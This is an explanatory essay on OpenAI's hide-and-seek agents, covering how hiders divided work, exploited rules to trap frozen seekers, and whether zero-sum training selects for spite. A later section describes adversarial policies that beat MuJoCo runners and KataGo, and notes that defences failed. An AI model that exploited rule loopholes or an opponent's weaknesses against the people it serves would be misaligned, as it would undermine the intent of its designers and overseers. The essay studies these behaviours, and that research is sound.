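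Competition also gives agents a purpose for using an exploit. Baker and colleagues trained other agents in the same simulated world without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. OpenAI describes these agents as moving objects around in a seemingly undirected way. The comparison was not designed to look for exploits, but if one of these agents happened to ride a box, it would have no particular reason to ride it to a fort.

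Competition can also produce a countermeasure without the designers' help. The hiders learned to stop seekers from box surfing under unchanged rules, whereas in the humanoid's case the researchers would have had to restore the cutoff themselves. But a team can learn a countermeasure only if it has some action that defeats the exploit. Seekers could not bring a ramp back through a wall, and on an endless floor they could not get around a hider that kept running behind its shield. In either case, the losing team has nothing useful left to learn, and the autocurriculum stops until someone changes the environment.

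## How members of a team divided the work

A countermeasure helps the hiders only if they finish it during the preparation phase, before the seekers can move. Hiders already had to build a fort in that time. Ramp defence and surf defence both added jobs, and hiders often finished the work by doing different jobs at the same time. If removing and locking the ramps took 50 steps and building the fort took 70, a lone hider would need 120 steps, but the preparation phase lasts only 96. Two hiders who took one job each would finish in 70.

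### What the hiders did

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes each hider bringing its own box to the site of the fort. Once the seekers could use ramps, one hider would secure the ramps while another built the fort. According to the TechCrunch article that the World Economic Forum reprinted, two hiders often didn't have time to both look for ramps, so one prepared the fort while the other was on "ramp patrol".

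In the quadrant environment, a simpler version of the game with one fixed corner room, one hider passes a box to its team-mate. Agents have no action for handing something over, so the first hider has to bring the box within reach and let go, and the other has to face it at close range and grab it. This could be joint work, as it appears to be, since the first hider's effort is useful only if its team-mate takes over, or the first hider may have just dropped the box and the other may have grabbed it because it was the nearest loose one.

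Nearly all the documented cases of divided work involve hiders. The closest example among seekers is the quadrant game in which both climb the same ramp, but they share a tool there without dividing much work. The asymmetric reward gives seekers less reason to specialise, because the team succeeds if just one of them gets into the fort.

The evidence is also one-sided, because the counts of objects moved and locked during preparation cover only the hiders. The published curves would not show whether one seeker watched an exit while another fetched a ramp.

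### What a count of locked boxes could show

One could try to measure the hiders' teamwork by counting the boxes that teams of different sizes lock during the preparation phase. However, neither a larger total nor an equal one would show whether the hiders had coordinated.

If a lone hider can already lock all three boxes in a sparsely furnished arena, adding team-mates can't increase the number locked.

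Hiders also have tasks other than locking boxes. A pair that divides the work perfectly, with one hider handling the ramps and the other the boxes, might lock no more boxes than a lone hider who ignores the ramps.

A team can lock more boxes than a lone hider even if its members ignore one another. Suppose each hider locks any given box with probability *p*, regardless of what its team-mates do. A pair then leaves a box unlocked with probability (1 − *p*)², so on average it locks 2 − *p* times as many boxes as a lone hider. For three hiders, the factor is 3 − 3*p* + *p*².

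| Share of boxes a lone hider locks | Increase with two independent hiders | Increase with three independent hiders | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 56% | 67% |
| 70% | 30% | 39% | 43% |

In the bottom row, a second hider adds 30 per cent of a lone hider's total and a third adds 9 per cent. So three hiders that completely ignored each other would lock 39 per cent more boxes than one, but the number of boxes locked per hider would fall by more than half.

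The number of locked boxes is a poor measure of coordination. Better measures would be how often teams of each size both secure the ramps and finish the fort, and how often two of their hiders go for the same object.

*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) measures how agents divide tasks scattered over a grid in a simulation. If several agents pick the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. Adding agents without adding tasks generally led to more of these clashes, and the number of different tasks taken up per agent fell. Members of a larger team can therefore each get less done, even without the ramps and forts of hide-and-seek.

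The same experiments suggest that reward would not show how well a team divided its work either. In 38 of the 121 comparisons where two learning methods earned returns within 1 per cent of each other, agents trained with one method lost turns to clashes at least twice as often as agents trained with the other. Two hide-and-seek teams could likewise earn the same reward even if one wasted much more effort.

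### Learning to share the work without messages

The team reward makes it worthwhile for a hider to do a job that helps only in combination with a team-mate's work. Dragging a ramp to the edge of the arena earns a hider nothing by itself, but if its team-mate has meanwhile built a fort, both receive +1 for every step the fort keeps them hidden. If the designers had instead rewarded each hider for the boxes it placed, a hider would have earned less by spending time on ramps.

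The value function receives information about the whole arena during training, so its estimates also reflect work that a team-mate can't see. If one hider locks a ramp behind a wall and the seekers later fail to get in, training does not attribute their failure to whatever the other hider was doing in the meantime.

The agents act only on what they can see and remember. That may be enough to divide the work, because the state of the objects shows most of what has been done. A hider can leave a locked box alone and deal with a ramp that is still loose beside the fort. Hiders can also watch any team-mates in view.

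Team-mates share one policy but can still take different jobs, because hiders seldom start in the same spot and whichever is nearer to a ramp can take it. Suppose instead that two hiders are side by side, equally far from the ramp, and each goes for it with probability *q*. The chance that exactly one goes is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than one half. But if they can see each other and choose again whenever both went or both stayed, then with *q* at one half the chance that they are still doing the same thing after five rounds is only 1 in 32.

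Agents trained with separate parameters also reached all six phases, though more slowly, so a shared policy wasn't essential. Separate networks could have let one agent specialise in ramps and another in building, but the progression didn't depend on such specialisation, since agents with a shared policy went through the same phases. When all agents share a policy, any specialisation has to arise afresh in each game, from where the hiders start and what they see.

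However, a shared reward and a value function with full information don't guarantee teamwork. In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) used both to train three predators to catch a faster prey. The predators averaged a reward of 13.7, against 1.85 for simple programmed ones that each ran straight at the prey. To test whether the trained predators responded to one another, the researchers made one of them move like a double pendulum, ignoring the prey, and measured how much its movements influenced the others. The influence was barely greater than among the simple chasers. Predators programmed to behave as if springs connected them showed a strong effect, so the method could detect coordination.

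Hiders have more opportunity to divide work than predators in a chase do, because their task contains several jobs that one agent may not have time to finish. Still, the predators show that agents trained this way can earn high reward through individual skill.

### Paying the idle hider

The team reward has a drawback, known as the credit assignment problem. When one hider pushes the last box into place and the value function's prediction jumps, training makes that push more likely, along with whatever the other hider was doing at the time, even if it was turning in circles. The value function has access to the full state of the game, so its prediction can reflect an improvement, but it doesn't identify which hider caused it. Over many games, the circling coincides with bad moments about as often as with good ones, so the errors cancel out. They still slow learning, and larger teams produce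 more of them.

In some teams one member never learns to contribute. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem and attribute it to partial observability. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it can happen when one agent learns a useful policy first. The other agent's exploration then tends to disrupt that policy, so training discourages the second agent from exploring. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that learners struggle to tell a team-mate's exploration from chance events in the environment. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes the problem as persisting in teams of language models.

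Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is a network that learns to split the team's predicted reward into a part for each agent. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) describes such splitting during centralized training as effective when one controls all the agents. In hide-and-seek, every hider instead received the whole team reward.

OpenAI's training setup helps prevent one hider from doing all the building while the other two do nothing, though this may have happened in some games. Some games have only one hider, which runs on the same policy as hiders in larger teams. It has no team-mate to do the work or make it unclear whose actions earned the reward, so a policy that could no longer build would lose. The skills it practises alone are then available in a team. This protection is only partial, because the policy could still learn to work when alone and idle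 in a team.

Laziness of this kind differs from free-riding, where an agent holds back because effort would reduce its own reward. *Sharing is Not Needed*, by Zhao, Tang and colleagues, simulated predators that lost reward for exerting force. When the group split the reward for a kill evenly, even a small penalty for movement made the predators almost stop moving. Hiders are not penalised for moving, and each receives the team's reward in full. If a hider's help raises the chance of an unbroken fort from 70 to 90 per cent, and the alternative is being in view throughout, its expected total rises by 0.2 × 288, or about 58 points, and so does its team-mate's. Hiders therefore have an incentive to help, provided that the effect of helping is detectable in training.

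The rule about locks probably helps too, because agents can unlock objects that their team-mates locked. Early in training, agents lock things more or less at random, so a hider may need a box that its team-mate has locked in a bad place. The hider can unlock and move it without any agreement between the two. If only the agent that locked an object could unlock it, the hider would have to wait for its team-mate to come back, and one hider's mistake could spoil the other's attempt at a fort.

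### Coordination or leftover jobs

Each hider may simply do the nearest useful job that is still undone, which would explain all this behaviour more simply than a joint plan. Two hiders that follow this rule will bring different boxes, because neither can take a box the other is already dragging. If one starts near the ramps, it will deal with them while the other builds.

Such a rule also suits a policy that has to play in teams of different sizes. A lone hider following it does every job in turn, and three hiders divide the jobs as they go. Fixed roles, such as builder and ramp guard, would have to change with the number of teammates.

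Doing the jobs that teammates leave undone is arguably a form of coordination. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, point out that agents can coordinate by reacting to changes the others make in the environment, even when their moves look unrelated. But they also found that agents working independently in parallel can easily be mistaken for a team. They trained two predators to hunt two prey on small grids and tested whether the two caught more together than one would expect from how each did with a random partner. If two random predators make 0.02 captures per step, and replacing either one with a trained predator raises this to 0.06, then two trained predators that hunt independently should reach about 0.10. Only a higher figure would show a gain from hunting together.

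On the smaller grid, the trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of training method and physical limits. They did better as a pair than separately in only two combinations, and both gains disappeared when the predators always took their best move instead of sometimes moving at random. Predators that each chased the nearest prey would produce much the same pattern. Teamwork wasn't necessary in this task because one predator could catch prey alone, and the predators stored their learned values in tables rather than neural networks. The result is therefore more useful as a caution against inferring teamwork from joint captures than as a prediction about how hiders behave.

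The test would need changing for hide-and-seek. A hider acting at random wanders into view and loses the whole team its reward, so almost any trained pair would seem to do better than its members do separately. A better test would compare what the hiders have done by the end of the preparation phase, such as locking both ramps and closing the fort.

A more direct approach is to interfere with what a hider knows about its team-mate. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) applies this approach to agents that choose their actions using named facts, such as whether a team-mate is holding soup in a cooking task. If removing the information about an agent leaves the team's performance unchanged, that agent probably isn't contributing. In a game of capture the flag, the same method showed that one agent acted as a defender and another dealt with both opponents and both flags. In hide-and-seek,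 one could remove team-mates from a hider's observations but leave all the boxes and ramps visible. If the hiders still divided the work just as well, they would need to know only which jobs were left.

Researchers could also stop a hider just after it sets off towards a ramp. A team-mate that does leftover jobs should notice that the ramp is still loose and lock it, but one that relied on the stopped hider to do so would keep building, and the seekers would get in.

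"Division of labour" is a fair description of what the hiders achieved, but without such tests there is no good evidence that they planned it. Testing could sensibly start with box passing, which is the hardest case to explain as leftover work. If hiders leave boxes halfway to a door just as often when no team-mate is near enough to take them, the passes were probably accidents that the other hider used.

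## How one team exploited the other

The strongest evidence that hiders coordinated comes from a food protection game, described in the appendix of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which they did not need to hide. Three hiders must keep two seekers away from 50 food pellets, using seven elongated boxes. The seekers receive +3 for each pellet they eat, and the hiders' reward is the negative of the seekers'.

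### Trapping the seekers

While the seekers were still unable to move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in. This was possible because the rule that freezes the seekers disables only their own actions, so other agents can still push them. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food instead.

The third hider waited, ready to put the box in place, while the other hiders pushed the seekers into the corner. This is harder to explain than the cases from hide-and-seek as a hider doing whatever its team-mates have left undone, because blocking the gap is useless until the seekers are behind it. A hider that did the nearest undone job would probably close the corner too early. But the third hider could still be following a simple rule, such as "close the corner once the seekers are in it", without predicting anything about its team-mates. Researchers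 could stop the other hiders halfway and see whether the third one keeps waiting or takes over the pushing.

The trap needs few boxes because a corner already has two walls. If we ignore its width, a box of length ℓ laid diagonally across a corner closes off a triangle of area ℓ²/4. All seven boxes laid end to end in a ring enclose about 3.6ℓ², which may or may not be enough to surround 50 pellets. A fort built against the walls could enclose more, but the hiders would still have to close every gap around the food, whereas the trap needs only one barrier. The hiders can extend that barrier with the other six boxes if one is too short to hold two seekers.

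But a partly failed trap can lose the hiders more points than an incomplete fort. If seekers can eat each pellet only once, the hiders' total lies between −150 and 0. A fort that leaves ten pellets outside loses the hiders 30 points, while a trap that holds only one seeker leaves the other free to eat everything it has time for. This may partly explain why the behaviour took so long to learn, about 7 × 10¹⁰ samples. If a sample is one time step of a whole game, and games last 240 steps as in hide-and-seek, that is about 290 million episodes. In the main game, that would fall between the emergence of ramp defence and box surfing. If each of the five agents contributes its own samples, the figure is about 58 million episodes.

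The penalty for leaving the play area can change which strategy is best, because one team can push the other over the boundary. Suppose a seeker loses 10 points for each step it spends outside, and the hiders gain those points. Each of those steps is then worth more to the hiders than three pellets, and keeping a seeker outside for 100 steps earns them 1,000 points, compared with 150 for all the food. The hiders would do best to push the seekers out and block the way back. If the penalty doesn't add to the hiders' reward, they would do better to trap the seekers in a corner.

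In two other variants, including the five-pellet version, the hiders ate the food themselves and built around it. The comparison with the food protection game is not controlled, so it does not establish that hiders build when the food is theirs and attack when it is the seekers'. The food protection game has ten times as many pellets as the five-pellet version, and the value of each pellet differs between the two games. More importantly, hiders in the five-pellet version could eat only while they were all out of sight, so a wall around the food also served as a hiding place. In the food protection game, hiders get no reward for being indoors.

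Trapping the seekers would have worked in the five-pellet version too, since a seeker behind a row of boxes can't see anyone eat. So the change in who eats doesn't by itself explain the change in tactics. An experiment to isolate its effect would change only which team gets the food and keep the arena, teams, boxes, pellets and visibility rule the same.

### Four senses of exploiting an opponent

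"Exploiting" the other team can mean at least four different things, and they call for different remedies.

| Sense | Example | What would remove the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's current habits | Seekers surf on spare boxes while hiders still leave them unlocked | The opponent changes its habits |
| Use of a handicap that the rules impose | Hiders build forts while the seekers cannot move | The designers change the rule |
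| Physical interference | Hiders push the seekers into a corner and wall them in | The opponent becomes able to resist or avoid the push |
| Use of objects the opponent has placed | Seekers climb a ramp that the hiders locked, to get onto a box | The opponent puts the object somewhere else |

One tactic can belong in several rows. The corner trap is physical interference, but it also depends on the handicap, because a seeker that could move would walk away before the box reached it.

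A best response is the most fragile of the four, because it may be excellent against one opponent and poor against the next. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models on two-player zero-sum games, reports that models trained against a fixed opponent learn to exploit its strategy, whereas models that play against themselves keep improving. *RevengeBench* (2026) deliberately uses a fixed opponent. A language-model agent revises the code of a counter-strategy over five rounds of 30 simulated games, in some cases after seeing the opponent's code. The instructions discourage tricks that would fail if that code were altered slightly. In hide-and-seek, the other team's learning discourages such tricks, as when the hiders began to lock the ramps.

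A handicap works differently because the seekers can't escape the preparation phase by learning to play better. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies a harsher version of this problem, in which an adversary removes some of the actions of agents trained by self-play, mostly in small poker games. Within one family of these games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The affected agents did not recover with more training.

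The hiders' corner trap in effect extends the seekers' 96-step handicap to the whole game. When the seekers can act again at step 97, they have nowhere to go. Without the trap, the preparation phase should be much less disruptive than the poker adversary, which does its damage by choosing the decisions that matter most. The phase always comes at the same time, and seekers have trained with it from the beginning.

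### Whether the hiders are hostile

An agent that pushes a paralysed opponent into a corner and walls it in looks hostile. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Harming someone as a means to something else doesn't count as spite.

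The behaviour of the hiders can't settle whether they are spiteful in this sense. Let *R*ₕ be the hiders' reward and *R*ₛ the seekers'. Suppose an agent gives weight *a* to its own reward and weight *b* to the seekers' loss, so that it tries to maximise

*U* = *aR*ₕ − *bR*ₛ,

where neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. In the food protection game *R*ₕ = −*R*ₛ, so

*U* = (*a* + *b*)*R*ₕ.

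A purely self-interested hider (*b* = 0) and a purely spiteful one (*a* = 0) therefore rank every possible strategy in the same order, and both would build the trap. Hiders gain reward exactly when they harm the seekers, so no number of recorded games would distinguish the two motives.

The trap is not evidence of spite, because the reward fully explains it. But training in a zero-sum game like this one does nothing to discourage spite. Macé and colleagues argue that such games may select for it, since lowering the other side's reward is a direct proxy for doing well. They suggest replacing these games, where possible, with tasks that teach the same abilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises a similar concern, that competitive training with several agents could select for undesirable dispositions. Both arguments are about what might happen, and neither shows that the hiders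 acquired such a disposition.

OpenAI's training method makes it even less natural to describe the agents as hostile to each other. One network plays both teams, so the policy that walls in a seeker in one game may play the walled-in seeker in the next. Any dislike of seekers would have to turn into dislike of hiders whenever the role changed.

That doesn't rule out spite. Macé and colleagues include spite towards particular groups in their definition, and people can be fierce about a side they have just been assigned to. But a network that had learned two jobs, guarding food and getting at it, would behave the same way even if it had no attitude towards the opponent.

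Telling the motives apart requires a situation in which harming the opponent brings no gain. Economists use such situations with people. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants received 40 pence that they could spend on reducing the bonuses of other people, who had worked on an earlier task. Participants knew from the instructions that they would gain no money by doing so. Anyone who spent the money must have had some other reason, though not necessarily simple malice. The experiment concerned people who had used a language model to look up answers, so a participant might have wanted to punish what seemed undeserved.

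In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models a comparable choice. One payoff table includes an option worth 5 points to the model and 7 to its peer, and another worth 4 and 1. A model that takes the second option gives up one point to reduce its peer's score by six. The first option earns the model more points and the second puts it ahead of its peer, although the paper describes this table as one in which those two goals align. Some models sacrificed points to reduce a peer's advantage, while others took as many as they could for themselves. Even these results don't establish spite, since a model may have understood the task as a contest to finish ahead.

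Tournaments have the same ambiguity. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a player who can secretly take 100 points off an opponent's score without losing any of their own. If prizes depend on points, the player has no reason to do it, but if they depend on rank, the player always has a reason to, because the opponent may drop below them in the table. Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, letting each play only against the other group, and ranking them only within their own. This would not help with the food protection game, because each hider team's score would still be defined as the seekers' loss even if hider teams were ranked only against each other.

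The reward itself has to change. One could add a second pile of food, in another colour, that the seekers can eat for the usual +3 per pellet without any loss to the hiders. If the seekers eat *x* pellets from the first pile and *y* from the second, then *R*ₛ = 3(*x* + *y*) but *R*ₕ = −3*x*. Suppose that guarding the second pile would keep the seekers from eating *n* of its pellets and would cost the hiders *c* points. An agent with the weights above would guard it only if

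3*bn* > *ac*.

A self-interested hider never guards the second pile if doing so lowers its own reward at all. With *n* = 20 and *c* = 6, a hider would guard it if it gave the seekers' loss more than a tenth of the weight it gave its own reward. The two piles need to be far enough apart that a single trap doesn't protect both. Otherwise the test couldn't distinguish a self-interested hider from one that also values the seekers' loss.

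The hiders have to learn that the second pile doesn't matter to them, but the training that teaches them this also discourages them from guarding it, so the informative part of the experiment would be the beginning. Researchers could take hiders from the zero-sum game, introduce the second pile, and measure how long they keep giving up reward to guard it. The hiders might just be in the habit of guarding food, so a control group could first learn to protect pellets from rolling balls, which crush the pellets but receive no reward. If the hiders from the zero-sum game kept guarding the second pile against seekers for much longer than the control group did, habit alone would be a less convincing explanation.

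### Opponents trained to disrupt a policy

The corner trap physically stops a seeker, but an agent can also win by making its opponent's policy fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated humanoid robots in MuJoCo, the physics engine that hide-and-seek also uses. In one game, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The runner had learned by self-play against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze its policy and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3 per cent of the time steps used in the original training.

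The new blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, which effectively blinded the runner to the blocker.

| Blocker | Blocker's win rate when the runner can see it | When the runner cannot |
|---|---|---|
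| Normal, from self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that couldn't see its opponent did worse against a normal blocker but almost always beat the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Behaving strangely wasn't enough to win, since a lifeless blocker that did nothing won less than 1 per cent of the time.

The corner trap still works under the same test, because a blindfolded seeker behind a locked box is just as stuck as one that can see. The trap should also hold a seeker from another training run or one controlled by a person, whereas the fallen blocker is a best response to one particular network. In this respect the hiders' trap is more robust, even though it looks more like cheating.

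Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. But when they repeated the attack on the improved runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. The first adversary had won by confusing the runner, while the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. The seekers in hide-and-seek made a similar change when they could no longer use the ramps and turned to boxes.

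The later work on the board game Go is more discouraging because the attacker hardly needed to change its approach. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that defeats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by capturing a group of stones that forms a ring. It wins even when KataGo examines up to ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

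Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo trained on positions from the attack and stopped losing to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 92 per cent of games. In the second, attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new adversary trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power won 81 per cent of its games against it. The third defence, a different type of neural network, didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

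The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go closely resemble the phases of hide-and-seek, so the failure of the Go defences is relevant to what we can conclude from those phases. Most of the successful Go attacks were variations on one idea, and the defender learned to stop each variation but not the underlying idea. Hiders that lock every loose object have a more general defence, because it doesn't depend on how a seeker would have used the object. But their advantage comes largely from the rules, which let hiders lock everything before the seekers can move, whereas Go players take turns from the start.

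*Reinforcement Learning* describes more recent experiments, with similar results, on the fighting game Street Fighter. They measured how exploitable a policy was by freezing it, training a new opponent against it, and recording how often the opponent won. Policies from two-player training were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in the single-player game, but it was still difficult to produce a policy that resisted exploitation.

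The method has also run into a problem in cooperative games that bears on the question of hostility. If researchers train an agent to find its partner's weaknesses by minimizing their shared score, it can succeed just by refusing to do its part. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They prevent it by requiring the adversary to play in a way that would be best with some possible partner. This rule is unnecessary in a zero-sum game, where an adversary raises its own reward by lowering its opponent's. When partners share a reward, an agent that harms its partner also harms itself, so one that does this anyway is visibly pursuing something other than the score.

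The same procedure could test whether locking everything, the hiders' last strategy, leaves seekers no way in. Researchers could freeze the hiders after surf defence and train new seekers against them from scratch. The original seekers had learned alongside the hiders, and after hundreds of millions of games spent on ramps and boxes, they may have stopped trying anything else. A way in that worked only against those particular hiders would be a weakness of their policy, but one that also worked against hiders from other training runs would be a candidate for the seventh phase that Baker and colleagues thought unlikely.

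## What the progression needs, and who has reproduced it

Training new seekers from scratch would take a very large amount of play. In the run that Baker and colleagues timed, the agents reached ramp defence, the fourth phase, after 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps. This took 34 hours, or about 1,080 games per second, with many copies of the arena running at once. At the same rate, the roughly 380 million games before box surfing would take about four days. The agents' network had only 1.6 million parameters.

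### Batch size and other design choices

Training alternates between playing and updating the policy, and each update averages over a batch of recent experience. The standard batch held 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive time steps. When Baker and colleagues halved it, the agents reached ramp defence in about as many episodes, but took more hours because the system had to make more updates. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training never converged.

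Noise is a likely reason the smaller batches failed. A new tactic starts as a few lucky episodes among thousands of ordinary ones, and their effect is easily lost when a batch is one eighth the size, because its average is about 2.8 times as noisy. But the average is only about 40 per cent noisier with 16,000 chunks, which failed, than with 32,000, which worked. Smaller batches often need a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments to the network at each update, and the paper lists only one rate. With a lower rate, 16,000 chunks might have been enough.

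Some seemingly minor rule changes could also greatly increase the training needed. One was letting agents unlock only the objects they had locked themselves, rather than any object their team had locked. This supports the idea that team-wide unlocking helps because hiders can undo each other's mistakes. Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes could have a similarly large effect. Fewer phases appeared when the arenas varied less.

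The network's design seems to have mattered less. The standard network uses self-attention to relate the objects in view to one another before combining them into a summary. A simpler network that only combined them needed more episodes but slightly less time, because each step took less computation.

### How credit reaches the preparation phase

Baker and colleagues also tried a value function limited to what the agent could observe. With the same computing budget, these agents never got past phase 3, ramp use. The value function matters so much partly because the formula that assigns credit to actions depends on it.

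The algorithm judges an action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better things went afterwards than the value function had predicted. Let *r*ₖ be the reward *k* steps after the action and *V*ₖ the value function's prediction at that moment. The surprise at that step is

δₖ = *r*ₖ + γ*V*ₖ₊₁ − *V*ₖ,

and the advantage adds up the surprises:

*A* = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The discount factor γ was 0.998 and λ was 0.95. λ gives later prediction errors less weight, which reduces the noise from events unrelated to the action.

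If a hider starts dragging a box at the first step, the first scored step is still 96 steps away, so its reward enters the estimate with a weight of (0.998 × 0.95)⁹⁶, or about 0.6 per cent. Baker and colleagues give the formula and the settings, but not this calculation or the ones that follow.

| Steps from action to reward | Weight of the reward in the advantage | Weight if only the discount applied |
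|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 59% | 98% |
| 24 | 28% | 95% |
| 48 | 8% | 91% |
| 96 | 0.6% | 83% |

Even if the hiders then stay out of sight for all 144 scored steps and earn a discounted total of about 103 points, those rewards themselves add only about 0.1 points to the estimate for that first action.

The algorithm cuts play into windows of 160 steps and ignores any reward that comes after a window ends. If 240-step episodes follow one another without gaps, the first 80 steps of every second episode fall in a window that ends before scoring begins, so the algorithm counts none of that episode's rewards for those steps.

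Nearly all the credit for early preparation must therefore come through the value function. Suppose a hider closes the last gap in a fort and the predicted return rises from 20 to 60. The push that closed the gap gets full credit for the increase of about 40 points, and whatever the hider did ten steps earlier gets 59 per cent of that credit.

The value function first has to learn that a closed fort is worth 60, and its training relies on the same short reach of about 20 steps. Its predictions therefore improve in stages, first for the start of the scored period, then for 20 steps earlier, and so on backwards. Covering the preparation phase takes roughly five stages, and an error at one stage carries over into the next.

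The delay can't be the only reason the restricted value function failed, because agents trained with it did learn to build forts, which also bring reward only after the preparation phase. Visibility may explain the difference. A hider inside a fort can see the boxes around it, but locked ramps are usually at the edge of the arena, behind walls or boxes. Suppose a team-mate locks the ramps out of sight in half of all episodes, and the hiders' total is +144 when it does and −44 when it doesn't. A value function that can't distinguish the two cases will predict 50 in both and be wrong by 94 points each time. Memory helps only with ramps the hider has seen or handled itself.

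The restricted version may also have been slow. Baker and colleagues call the full-state value function critical "at the given scale", which leaves open whether a longer run would have reached ramp defence without it. Another test would be to raise λ to 0.99 and lengthen the windows. The first scored reward would then reach an action 96 steps earlier with a weight of 31 per cent, though with more noise. If agents with the restricted value function then learned ramp defence, the delay would have been a large part of the problem.

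### Reproductions from 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released the code for the game but not Rapid, the system that trained the agents, so other groups needed their own way to generate that much play. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, built a system for this kind of training and ran the full game with the original network and settings. Their agents went through the first four phases. None of the existing academic systems they tried could handle training at that scale.

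Mei and colleagues reached ramp defence up to three times faster than OpenAI when ordinary processors ran the agents' policies, and up to five times faster when graphics processors (GPUs) did. A fivefold speed-up would cut OpenAI's 34 hours to just under seven. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its hardware, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up came from better software and how much from more machines. Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the play area without lengthening the game. Ramp defence then took almost twice as long to emerge on the same hardware.

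OpenAI's main curves come from three independent runs. Even if all three went through every phase, the process could still be fairly unreliable. If each run had only a 50 per cent chance of going through every phase, all three would still do so one time in eight.

*AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) provides better evidence on this, though for a different arena. Kanitscheider and Edwards worked at OpenAI and used the simpler quadrant environment, but enlarged it from 6 to 9 metres to make discoveries harder. Two hiders played two seekers. In some runs the starting positions were random. In others, a second learning system, called a teacher, placed the boxes and the ramp at the start of each game. The teacher was rewarded for choosing positions from which the agents seemed to have more to learn, and Kanitscheider and Edwards compared three ways of measuring this.

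| Starting positions | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher seeks positions where a copy of the policy, trained to imitate it, acts differently | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher seeks positions where two value functions disagree | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher seeks positions where the value function predicts badly | 100% | 100% |

Each condition had at least eight runs, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance. The hiders soon learned to barricade themselves in every condition, but in about 40 per cent of the runs with random positions, the seekers never learned to use a ramp, even though one was available. Fewer than half of the runs that reached ramp use went on to ramp defence.

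The pressure each tactic creates for the next is not enough by itself to produce it. A barricade gives seekers a reason to use a ramp, but they first have to do so by accident. Kanitscheider and Edwards point out that such accidents are rarer in a larger arena. The teacher made them more common without changing the rules, the reward or the opponents.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, used a related idea to reduce the experience needed for training. They illustrate it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player scores only by winning all *n* rounds. With ten rounds and random play, this happens once in 59,049 games, so a learner that always starts from the first round rarely gets a reward. If it practises the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the experience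 it needs grows in proportion to *n* instead of 3ⁿ.

"Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning" reproduced all four phases with half as much experience as ordinary self-play needed, using two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. About 70 per cent of new games started from stored situations from earlier games, with preference given to those where the value function was changing fast or where the two sides' value functions disagreed. While the hiders were learning to build forts, many games began with a hider already in the room. Later, many began with the seeker close to a wall.

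Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), the only one of these groups with no author in common with the 2019 paper, changed the game the most. *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* let the agents fly. It left out ramps, since flying agents don't need them, and added rooms with doors and windows that hiders could block. The hiders trained on four levels of increasing difficulty and received a reward for each opening they closed. Hiders trained without the easier levels learned only to run away in the 3.3 million steps of the comparison.

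Kamal and colleagues report running and chasing, then fort building. They also count seekers flying up to a window as "ramp use", which is too generous because these seekers use no object. Because hiders earned points directly for blocking doors, the experiment doesn't test whether tool use appears when hiders earn points only for hiding.

Their speed comparison confuses steps with episodes. They write that shelters took 2.3 million steps instead of OpenAI's 25 million, but OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps in total. The ratio is therefore about 2,600 to one, far larger than they claim. This difference is little evidence about their method, because their task was so much easier.

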